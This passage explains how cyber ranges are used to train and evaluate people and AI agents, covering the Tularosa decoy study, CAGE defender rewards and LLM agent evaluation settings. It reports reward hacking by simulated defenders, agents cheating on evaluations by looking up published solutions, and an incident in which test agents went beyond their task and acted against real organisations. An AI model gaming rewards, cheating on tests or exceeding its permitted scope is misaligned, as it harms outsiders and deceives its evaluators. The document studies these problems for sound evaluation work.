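The range's records of what players do can provide more objective data. *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2023), a review of research that uses such records, cites work by Kaie Maennel on finding evidence of learning in digital data from exercises, and a study by Maennel and colleagues on using technical exercises in university admissions. One could, for example, measure how long a team takes to notice an intruder on each day of an exercise. If the time falls from 90 minutes to 30, the team may have learned something, but the later intrusion may also have been easier to detect, or the team may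 have been more suspicious by then.

Training that adapts to the player makes such comparisons even harder. KYPO's developers describe this approach in *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023). Giving a struggling student an easier task may well help them learn, but finishing a task then no longer indicates the same level of skill in every student.

There is very little evidence about how trainees later perform at work. None of these Masaryk studies compares how trained and untrained staff handled real incidents. This comparison is difficult because serious incidents are rare, no two are alike, and employers rarely want to publish their failures. Results from repeated exercises are a poor substitute. The University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won the Partners' Run in 2026 for the second year in a row, but they may have won because of training,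 because they chose strong members, or because they knew the format.

An employer with many security teams could run a more convincing study by choosing at random which teams attend an exercise this year and which attend next year, then sending an unannounced red team to all of them before the second group attends. If the teams that had already attended caught the intruders sooner, the exercise would be the most likely reason. Until somebody runs such a study on a reasonable scale, organisers can say with some confidence that people value exercises, but not how many real attacks the exercises help to stop.

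### The Tularosa study

Researchers can also use a range to study how people behave. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019) points out that CTF events rarely aim to measure human performance or psychology, and recommends controlled experiments instead. Its example is the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked a simulated company network, some of them facing decoys.

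*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which each participant worked alone on a separate copy of a network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. To make the network look in use, the researchers created 130 user accounts and had staff generate some activity in the logs. In half of the conditions they added 50 decoys, which answered a scan much as a real machine would but could not be broken into. Separately, they told some participants that there might be deception on the network. This produced four groups on the first day, one for each combination of decoys or no decoys with a warning or no warning.

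The researchers did not use flags because they feared that flags would change participants' goals and might reveal the decoys. They asked participants to imagine that they already had a foothold in the network and to collect as much useful information as they could without endangering future operations. This was closer to a real assignment, but it made success harder to define, and some participants were unsure when they had finished.

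The researchers therefore logged keystrokes and network traffic, filmed the screens, and asked participants to report their findings in a chat program as they went. Those who agreed also took tests of personality and reasoning and wore wristbands that measured heart rate. The red teamers were on average less indecisive than a comparison group of students, but did not differ significantly from them in fluid intelligence or working memory. Such general tests evidently miss much of what makes someone good at breaking into networks.

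Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 participants. Those who faced decoys made less progress on several measures:

| Measure | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Real machines targeted (average) | 32 | 23 |
| Keystrokes on the attack computer (average) | 10,564 | 8,734 |
| Data sent to real machines (average) | 0.32 GB | 0.24 GB |
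| Participants seen copying valuable files | 13 | 6 |

The difference in copied files fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a particular machine were wasted on a decoy.

Attackers who were warned about possible traps triggered their first decoy alert sooner than those who were not, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21. They seem to have gone looking for the traps, and one wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Participants who faced decoys without a warning often repeated an attack that could not work, and tended to blame themselves or their tools.

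This is unusually good evidence because the participants were professionals and faced nearly identical networks. But the 2021 analysis tested many measures and left out nonsignificant differences between pairs of groups, so chance may account for some of the reported effects. Everyone in a session also had the same condition where possible, so a difference between sessions could look like an effect of the decoys.

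The task was also unlike the participants' normal work. Most usually worked in groups of two or three for one or two weeks, but here each worked alone, with one day per network. There were no real users, and no human defender responded to the alerts. A decoy that slows an attacker by an hour may be much more useful when a defender uses that hour to respond.

### AI agents in human exercises

Operators increasingly have AI available in their work, so organisers have begun to include it in training. After Locked Shields 2026, the CCDCOE representative quoted by Janes called large language models a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence, and said the technology had not existed in its current form a year earlier. This is an experienced organiser's impression and is not backed by a measurement.

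In an experiment at the 2025 Crossed Swords exercise, participants planned an operation first without AI, then with an openly available language model that could look up passages in the scenario and in NATO's planning manuals. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the exercise's directors, reports that the model produced in seconds what would otherwise have taken hours to compile, but that an expert still had to check its output for errors and gaps. The participants already knew the problem when they got the model, so having half of them start with AI would have separated its effect from that of practice.

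NATO's 2026 cyber exercise was held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its models for authorised security work. The organisers emphasised human oversight.

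Operators who send AI agents into a network have to learn to decide what an agent may touch, notice when it misreads a result, and stop it before it does damage. In a simulated power company, the white team would want to know whether a person approved the agent's most dangerous step or only read about it later. Scores also become harder to interpret, because a good result could come from a skilled operator or from a capable agent that needed little help. Fox and Lion reports no scores from the exercise. To measure what the agents contributed, organisers could have comparable teams play the same network with and without agents.

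AI can also take the place of human teammates. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns the card game Backdoors & Breaches into a tabletop exercise that one person can play in a web browser. The game hides four cards that represent stages of an attack, from the first break-in to the theft of data. Each turn, the player and several teammates played by a language model choose an investigative procedure, which succeeds on a roll of 11 or more on a 20-sided die. Certain rolls, or three failures in a row, trigger an unexpected event.

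A separate AI tutor answers questions using 77 web pages about the attacks and tools on the cards. Anwar and Liu instructed the AI teammates and tutor to help only as much as necessary. The AIs should first wait, then ask the player to explain a choice, and offer clues before revealing any part of the solution. In an ordinary tabletop exercise, a human facilitator provides this help, which makes it hard for one person to practise alone.

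Anwar and Liu tried the system with four graduate students, who each played for about an hour and then filled in a questionnaire. All four answered all three knowledge questions correctly, but they may have already known the answers, since they took no quiz beforehand and there was no comparison group. They were more willing to prepare with the AI version (4.25 out of 5 on average) than with the card game (2.25), but they had not used the cards in the study. The questionnaire also asked them to imagine preparing for a job interview a few days away and told them that the card game was meant for groups and needed a facilitator, so almost anyone would prefer the version that can be played alone. Anwar and Liu plan larger studies that test players before and after the game and compare players with and without the tutor.

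## How AI agents are trained in simulated networks

A program trained by reinforcement learning usually gets only a numerical reward after each move, whereas human trainees can ask the red team after an exercise what they missed. Most of the programs that compete to defend simulated networks learned this way. LLM agents start with far more knowledge because their models were trained on a lot of text about computer security, but researchers now train them by trial and error too.

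### The learning loop

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists, describes the usual arrangement as one in which the agent controls only the defence. Everything else, including the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker, is its environment.

The state is the simulator's complete description of the network, and the observation is the part the agent sees. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders on the 13-machine network of CAGE Challenge 2, where the observation is 52 bits, four for each machine. The attacker can control a machine without leaving any sign in those bits.

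In this network, the agent can then wait, monitor, analyse a machine, remove malicious programs, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. Counting every target and type separately gives 145 choices. The attacker and the users also act, the simulator updates the state, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward.

The agent's policy, normally a neural network, turns each observation into a probability for every action. At first the choices are mostly random. After a batch of games, the training software makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected, and less likely if they led to worse ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Bates and colleagues trained each CAGE 2 defender for 2.5 million turns, or 25,000 games of 100 turns. They repeated the training 25 times because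 chance can make one run turn out much better than another.

### A short game with invented numbers

Training aims for a high discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards in a game, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A penalty 50 turns later has about 0.5% of its original weight if γ is 0.9, and about 60% if γ is 0.99. An agent with a low discount factor therefore has little incentive to guard against an intruder who waits.

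Suppose an office has one laptop and one file server. At the end of each turn, the defender loses 2 points for every machine the attacker controls. The defender also loses 1 point for each machine it restores. The attacker moves first in each turn, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Turn | Events | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker takes the laptop; defender monitors | −2 | −2.00 |
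| 2 | Attacker takes the server; defender analyses the laptop | −4 | −3.60 |
| 3 | Defender restores the laptop; attacker still has the server | −3 | −2.43 |
| 4 | Defender restores the server | −1 | −0.73 |
| 5 | Attacker fails to get back in; defender waits | 0 | 0.00 |

The return is −8.76. A defender that did nothing would get −14.38, because the attacker would keep both machines from the second turn onwards.

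### How a reward goes wrong

Now suppose another defender restores the laptop every turn, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Even if the attacker breaks in every time, the restoration ends the intrusion before the simulator counts the machines, and the attacker never reaches the server. Although the laptop's owner can't get any work done, this defender loses 1 point a turn and finishes with −4.10, much better than the defender that investigated first.

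Hicks and colleagues use the term reward hacking for an agent that gets a high reward without achieving what its designers wanted. In this example, the designers could charge another 3 points whenever a restoration interrupts a user:

| Defender | Original return | Return with the user penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates, then restores both machines | −8.76 | −13.38 |
| Restores the laptop every turn | −4.10 | −16.38 |
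| Does nothing | −14.38 | −14.38 |

Constant restoration is now worse than doing nothing. But the 3 points are as arbitrary as the other numbers. Designers of real simulators have the same problem, because they have to decide how many interrupted employees are as bad as one stolen database. If the simulator doesn't simulate users, the designers can't measure the interruptions, and Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender may then learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal work.

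The count in the example also misses intrusions, since the attacker was on the laptop during every turn but left before the count. Bates and colleagues therefore recorded the most machines the attacker held at any point in a turn. They used this measure to compare elaborate rewards, which had many penalties, with simple ones that mainly gave a point for a secure network. In an abstract 50-machine network, defenders with the best simple reward let the attacker hold 6.6 machines on average, compared with 16.1 for the elaborate reward.

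The advantage was much smaller in CAGE 2, at 1.29 machines against 1.41. The defenders with the simple reward restored machines less often, even though restoring carried no penalty, and kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines. But they let the attacker disrupt the most important server 0.28 times per game, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, so an organisation that cared mainly about that server might prefer the standard reward.

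### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) contests run on CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. Challenges 1 and 2 involved a small company network, while Challenge 3 required several defenders to protect a network of drones.

Challenge 4 combined the two ideas by putting a team of defenders in a company-style network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers designed it to test whether agents that learn as a team could defend such a network. Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others one byte per turn. Actions take different numbers of turns, such as five for a restoration and two for an analysis. According to the organisers' page for *CAGE Challenge 4*, the simulated users sometimes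 raise false alerts or fall for phishing, and penalties are larger for problems in mission-critical areas during a mission.

Under the reward in Challenge 4, the team loses points when users can't work or reach a service. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, including orders it discards. It discards an order, without an error message, if the defender is still busy with an earlier action.

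Rice and colleagues tested two leading entries, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which normally lose about 191 and 131 points per game. Both check whether a defender is busy before sending it an order. When the researchers switched off this check, H-MARL Expert carried out exactly the same actions but lost another 146 points. The network was no less secure, so someone who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the defence had got worse.

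### LLM agents and learned agents in CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared four teams in this contest: five LLM agents, five agents trained by reinforcement learning, a mixed team with one LLM agent, and a team that did nothing. The reinforcement learning agents were a version of KEEP that the researchers had trained with an added messaging system. Each test consisted of two 500-turn games, and the attackers included stealthy and aggressive ones.

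The LLM agents received a written summary of the observation and answered with an action and a reason. Their instructions described them as security experts defending a network and did not mention a game or a reward. The only history they received each turn was a note of their last action and whether it had worked.

The learned team lost 493 points on average, while the LLM team, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, lost 2,547. Not counting training time, the learned team was also about 104 times faster, taking 45 seconds per test compared with the LLM team's 78 minutes. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting services, the LLM team did worse than no defence.

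Two games is a small sample, but a gap of about 2,000 points is too large to attribute to chance. The cause is less clear. The learned agents were trained on this reward, while the LLM agents were given no information about it. The instructions also left out the option to wait, so the LLM agents had to issue orders even when busy, and the simulator would have discarded those orders. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model even in 2025, so its score is poor evidence of what current models can do.

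The learned agent mostly monitored, waited and removed malicious programs, and its score varied little between attackers. An LLM agent in the mixed team, using the stronger o3-mini, instead set up many decoys and avoided restorations, perhaps because its instructions warned that restorations disrupt users. The LLM agent needed no training in the simulator and could use messages from the learned agents. It also gave readable reasons for its actions, but some were wrong because it confused one teammate's message with another's or changed the meaning of an action.

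Shaikh and colleagues combined the two approaches in one attacking agent. An LLM chose the general plan, and a smaller learned program picked each action. The program got 5 points for breaking into a machine, 1 for following the LLM's plan and a small penalty for departing from it. In their tests, LLMs of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could not sustain a long attack alone. Much larger models have since completed long attacks on AISI's ranges, so this weakness doesn't apply to LLM agents in general.

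### Training LLM agents on running software

An LLM agent can also learn by practicing in an executable environment, where its commands run on real software and a program checks the result. CTF challenges suit this well because flags are easy to check automatically.

One method is to train the model to imitate successful attempts. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a system that automatically turns public CTF challenges into containers, which are small isolated packages of software. Agents attempt the challenges, and the attempts that pass the check become training examples.

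Agents can learn by imitation even without a running environment. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a language model reads people's written solutions to old CTF challenges and invents the commands and computer responses that might have led to them. Training on these invented sessions raised models' scores on three sets of CTF challenges by up to 11.4 percentage points. This method avoids the work of rebuilding old challenges, but an incorrect invented response could teach the model the wrong effect of a command.

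The other method is reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) uses Random-Crypto, a generator that produces challenges from 50 families of algorithms and changes the numbers and the flag each time. The model attempts each challenge several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from attempts that did better than the group's average. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small, 4-billion-parameter model for the single task of gaining higher privileges on a Linux machine.

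A reward given only for finding the flag is much harder to learn from than a reward for keeping the network secure. Bates and colleagues note that a defender usually starts with a secure network, so it collects points from the first turn. An attacker starts without the flag and would probably never find it by typing random commands. An LLM can learn from this reward more easily because its existing knowledge makes at least a few early successes likely.

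Agents still seem to learn things from practice that they can't learn from examples. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent called Pentest-R1, which learned first from recorded examples and then from its own attempts. It performed substantially worse without the second stage. The survey concludes that agents can use practice to discover attacks that no human example contains.

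### Why skills fail to transfer

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The simulated machines, users and attackers may behave unrealistically, or the designers may have chosen the wrong observations, actions and rewards. One example of the second problem is giving an agent what workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a list of the machines an attacker controls. No real defender has such a list, so an agent that relies on it has learned a skill it can't use on a real network.

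Even moving an agent to another simulator can be difficult. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in Cyberwheel, where it won 99.1% of its games. They then translated its observations and actions for a similar simulator, NetSecGame, where it won only 47.4%. In CyberBattleSim it won none and did almost nothing, because the same positions in its observations now held different information.

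Adding a program that made observations from the two simulators more alike raised the success rate in CyberBattleSim to 20 out of 20. On emulated machines, Saika and colleagues report that the transferred agents chose a similar mix of actions to an agent made for that environment. This is weak evidence of skill, since an agent can choose the right kinds of action in the wrong order. Saika and colleagues still consider emulation an open problem because attack tools may not match the installed software, results may arrive late, and services don't always respond in the same way.

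Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders on 2 million simulated turns, then ran them on 37 virtual machines in a Swedish defence research range. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. The defenders could shut down machines or cut them off from other parts of the network, and both actions added to the cost. One defender had trained with accurate alerts and another with a few false and missing ones. The average costs with simulated users present, where lower is better, were:

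| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker exploring the network |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: respond to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with some wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators (five in total) | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender that had trained with accurate alerts shut down far too much, because ordinary users caused false alarms. Adding alert errors to the simulator helped a lot. Doing nothing still scored better than any automated defence when the attacker took the direct route, partly because that attacker captured few valuable machines and shutdowns carried a heavy penalty.

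Other problems appeared only on the virtual machines. Commands sometimes failed, but the defender acted as if they had worked. An early version of the blocking action also cut off a machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer detect activity on it. Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. For several rounds the attacker was broken, and the researchers mistakenly credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed only when a defender that did nothing also got an excellent score.

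### How this differs from human training

At ten seconds a turn, a person would need more than nine months without a break to play 2.5 million turns. Human trainees have to learn from far fewer attempts, and they can because they already know what a password is and why a payroll server matters. A new reinforcement-learning agent starts without that knowledge, and restoring the payroll server is one of 145 numbered actions it can choose. An LLM agent's training text includes descriptions of payroll servers, but the agent may have had no practice with one that stops responding halfway through a command.

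Human trainees can also get more detailed feedback than agents trained on numerical rewards. In a debrief, an instructor can explain that a trainee restored the right machine but forgot to change the stolen password. An agent that receives a reward of −3 gets no such explanation and has to find the missing step by trying alternatives. LLM agents fall in between, since they can read error messages during an attempt but may get only a pass or fail at the end.

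Both people and programs can learn the details of a particular range instead of the skill it is meant to teach, as the players of Microsoft's small CyberBattleSim game did. Programs have more opportunity to do this because they play thousands of games. CybORG changes only some values at each reset, while the simulator in *NASimJax* (2026) generates a new network for each game and is fast enough for a billion training steps on networks of 40 machines. In a single comparison with KEEP, Rice and colleagues found that training on one fixed layout gave better scores at first but ended 70 points behind training on varied layouts.

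An LLM agent may also remember published solutions. Random-Crypto changes the numbers and flags in its puzzles so that the agent cannot repeat an old answer, although it can still recognise the type of puzzle. Such recognition may be a legitimate skill, since human experts also recognise familiar weaknesses.

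## What an LLM agent is given to play with

Even after training, an LLM agent's results depend on the tools the evaluator gives the model and how long it is allowed to work. One evaluator might give it a full set of security tools and days to work, while another might give the same model a bare command line and stop it after a few dozen commands.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can get a customer list out of a simulated company. The prompt, the text the model receives at the start, states the goal, the machine the agent starts on, and the rules, such as leaving alone the computers that run the range. It also describes the tools, which may only be a way to run commands on the starting machine.

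A few turns later, the agent has scanned a neighbouring machine and received a line of text listing a file-sharing service. The model might now write that shared folders often hold internal documents, then add a command to list the folders. Because a model only produces text, the command does nothing until the scaffold runs it. The scaffold is the ordinary software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. It picks out the command, runs it, and collects the result, which may be a list of folders or an error message. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute runs such actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems.

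The scaffold then adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model can read when it makes its next choice, and the next turn begins.

The model has no memory of its own between turns, so the scaffold sends it the whole context again each time. This is why long runs use so much text. Evaluators measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn and 100,000 on the hundredth, or about 5 million in total:

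1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

Most of this is repeated text, which AI companies can store and process more cheaply. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents outside cybersecurity, therefore counts each stored input token as a tenth of a new one and each output token as two. By that method, the 100 turns would use about 0.6 million tokens, plus a little for the output. Two tests with a stated budget of 5 million tokens may allow very different amounts of work if they count tokens differently.

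### Where the loop fails

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The smallest limit among the models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* was 200,000 tokens. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, a method known as compaction. If the summary leaves out a password the agent found earlier, the agent has to find it again, and may not know that it ever had it. An agent can look back through notes as a human tester can, but only if it has somewhere to save them and remembers to read them.

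Agents can also repeat themselves, for example by retrying a failed command with trivial changes. In experiments outside cybersecurity, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used a second model to compare the agent's answers and ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. This saves money, but it also stops an agent that would have tried something new the fourth time.

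Graphical interfaces are a problem for an agent that has only a command line. A person who opens a firewall's settings page can click on a menu, but the agent receives the page's code, and the menu may not exist until a browser runs that code. The agent may therefore fail at a step that requires no security knowledge. The evaluator can add a tool that sends the model screenshots and carries out its clicks, although screenshots use up tokens and a click can miss its button.

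Some programs take minutes or hours to finish, and a simple scaffold waits for each one before it lets the model continue. A program that never finishes can therefore end the run, whereas a person would open another window. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had this problem on Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. In eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5, a tool hung or the network connection dropped, so the agent found at most one flag. An average of all ten runs would therefore mostly have measured the reliability of the equipment. The best run found eight flags.

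Their agents also occasionally stopped during long sessions to wait for instructions, so a human operator typed "continue". The operator gave no tactical advice, but an unattended test might have recorded these pauses as failures.

### The settings and their human counterparts

Evaluators have to choose at least ten settings, and readers need to know them to interpret the score. Some settings have an obvious equivalent in a test of human players, and others have none.

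| Setting | What the evaluator decides | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Whether the agent starts outside the network or already controls a machine | The same choice |
| Credentials | Which passwords or keys the agent receives | A login for the tester |
| Tools | Which programs the agent can run, and whether it can use a graphical interface | The tester's computer and software |
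| Documentation | Whether the agent gets network maps, manuals or hints | A briefing |
| Internet access | None, selected sites or everything | The same choice |
| Scaffold | How the software prompts the model, stores information and handles errors | No close counterpart; notes and checklists do part of the job |
| Parallel agents | How many agents work at once, and whether they can communicate | Team size |
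| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write | None; paid working hours are the nearest |
| Wall-clock limit | How much real time the run may take | A deadline |
| Refusals and filters | Whether the safeguards against harmful requests are active | None; a person may refuse, but nobody can switch that off |

Attackers and defenders often start with very different information. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the attacking agent a login for its own machine and the address of an entry point. In the ranges with the most realistic scenarios, the defending agent received a description of the whole network, the administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. This reasonably imitates a company that knows its own network, but a defender's success under these conditions doesn't show that it is more capable than the attacker.

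Differences in documentation can also make a comparison between agents and people unfair. The company behind Dante provides a hint for each flag, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues withheld the hints from their agents. Anyone comparing the agents with human customers would need to know whether those customers used the hints.

The same experiments show how easily one setting, such as internet access, can distort a conclusion about another, such as whether agents can communicate. With the newer model Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent found 14 flags, as did a main agent that could create helpers working separately. A team of agents that could communicate found 19, but it had internet access and had looked up published solutions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could verify only 14 of its flags, which is no more than the single agent found. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of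 its cyber capability evaluations.

Parallel agents running the same model share the same knowledge and may all overlook the same weakness, whereas members of a human team usually have different training and experience.

Evaluators who set a wall-clock limit have to decide what the clock includes. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in mobile apps, allows two hours per run but records times of up to 134.6 minutes, because some of these times also include setting up the environment, replaying the attack and cleaning up. An agent's time also depends on how quickly the AI company's servers respond, which is unrelated to its skill. A player who knows about a limit can plan for it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the agent can check how much of its ten hours and its token budget remains.

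The last row of the table covers two kinds of safeguard. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, and many also run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous activity. Developers let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test models with the classifiers switched off, so AISI warns that its recent results on the Zero Energy range don't show how the models perform with safeguards active, as in public use. Tests without safeguards are more useful for estimating what a model could do if somebody got around them, but evaluators have to leave them on to learn what an ordinary customer could do.

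### How much a token budget can change

Of the settings an agent is given, the token budget has the best-measured individual effect. AISI summarises many of its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the strongest models' estimated horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Testing the same models only at the smaller budget would therefore badly underestimate them.

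Low token budgets limit agents most on long tasks. AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship varied a lot between tasks, but on average a task that takes people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. No model AISI had tested by then could complete The Last Ones, its 20-hour corporate range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

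This also limits what evaluators can achieve by running many short attempts. If they split 30 million tokens into three attempts of 10 million, the agent starts again from the first machine each time. A fresh start may help on a short puzzle, because the agent might try a better idea, but on a long range the agent loses all its progress.

Larger token budgets have diminishing returns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost only around $10, but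 evaluators have to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its long-term comparisons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, the newest models solve too many tasks for anyone to calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The low limit may also understate progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over about a year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

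METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests that evaluators can report the score alone if extra spending barely changes it and the budget was reasonable. If extra spending keeps raising the score, they need a measure that takes the spending into account.

One such measure, which Irregular proposes, is the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator runs ten attempts at each of three budgets:

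| Cost per attempt | Successes out of 10 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 5 | $20 |
| $30 | 6 | $50 |

In this invented example, $10 is the most economical budget because much of the extra money in the last row goes to attempts that were already hopeless. But an attacker with plenty of money might still pay $30 for the higher chance of success. Someone assessing the risk from a wealthy government should therefore look at the highest budgets, while the lower ones better indicate what a criminal with little money could do.

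### Elicitation

Elicitation means looking for the setup in which a model performs best. Evaluators typically read the transcripts of failed runs, which record the instructions, the model's comments and the results of its commands. They might give the agent a file for notes if it kept losing passwords, or change the prompt if it gave up early, and then run the test again. Ideally, they do this on practice tasks separate from the scored ones, since otherwise they may adapt the setup to the answers.

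Giving a model a carefully prepared scaffold is most like letting human testers bring their own software and practise on a similar network first. Testing a model in a hastily written scaffold may be much like judging a professional on an unfamiliar computer with half the usual programs missing, which few people would do.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone can't show how much better a model would do with more work on its setup. The improvement can be large. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research by Wei and colleagues in which attackers could improve an agent's capability by over 40% within a fixed computing budget. But a better setup doesn't make all models equally good. On Dante, the small model alias2-mini found only one flag even when run as a team, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 on its own.

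Evaluators can also let an agent submit several answers and tell it whether each one is correct. In the cyber tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no information about partial progress. A flag makes this kind of feedback easy to give, but an intruder looking for a company's most valuable file gets no confirmation of having found it.

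*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses deliberately simple methods that are the same for every model, so its results are a lower limit on what the models can do. Identical conditions make the comparison cleaner, but the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. Finding each model's maximum requires adapting the setup to that model, and then the differences between models may partly reflect how much effort the evaluator put into each one.

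Success is also stronger evidence of an agent's ability than failure is of its inability. An agent that completes a range without shortcuts can do so in at least one setup, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget, and no amount of elicitation can completely rule that out.

### Changing one component at a time

Evaluators can vary one setting at a time to find out why a result changed. Stormbreaker, a testbed from the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, supports this approach for AI in power systems and industrial equipment. CESER (2026), the department's cybersecurity office, lists the model, instructions, prompts, guidance on particular skills, tools and target environment among the things that affect a result. It argues that ordinary comparisons vary only the model, running each one on the same tasks.

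Stormbreaker's "configuration transfer" lets users change one or more components and measure the effect. Suppose an agent diagnoses a fault in a simulated substation in 16 of 20 runs. The evaluator removes only the equipment manual, and the agent succeeds in just 6, so the manual was evidently important. The evaluator then puts it back and tries a shorter prompt. A second method, "limit discovery", makes a scenario harder until the model fails, which helps when a model passes every test at the original difficulty.

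CESER's announcement gives no results, so it is too early to say how much evaluators can learn from the testbed. Changing one setting at a time can also miss settings that help only in combination. For example, a large token budget may do little if the scaffold can't summarise the context when it fills up, and a good summary method has no effect if the run ends before then. An evaluator who tried each improvement alone could wrongly reject both.

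Testing every combination of settings soon becomes expensive. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 combinations. At $10 a run and five runs per combination, a single task would cost $51,200. Evaluators therefore have to guess which settings are likely to interact.

### When agents acted outside the range

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a routine cyber test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*). Staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's investigation found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

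Several settings contributed to this behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools, the developers' classifiers were off, and the instructions did not specifically forbid such actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. But the settings don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same with correct instructions. Of the 19 recorded actions, 17 came from one of the seven models AISI tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

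AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design, and that it can resume most of its evaluations. AISI had also promised more checks that each task is described correctly and can be solved by the intended route. Errors in prompts had previously mainly threatened the accuracy of scores, but now they were a safety problem as well.

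The restrictions make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can look up an unfamiliar error message, download a specialised program or read the manual for an old piece of equipment. Evaluators can copy common tools and manuals into the range, but they have to guess what the agent will need. If they guess wrong, the agent may fail because it lacks a program that any attacker could quickly download. Supplying exactly the right program and little else, however, gives away part of the solution.

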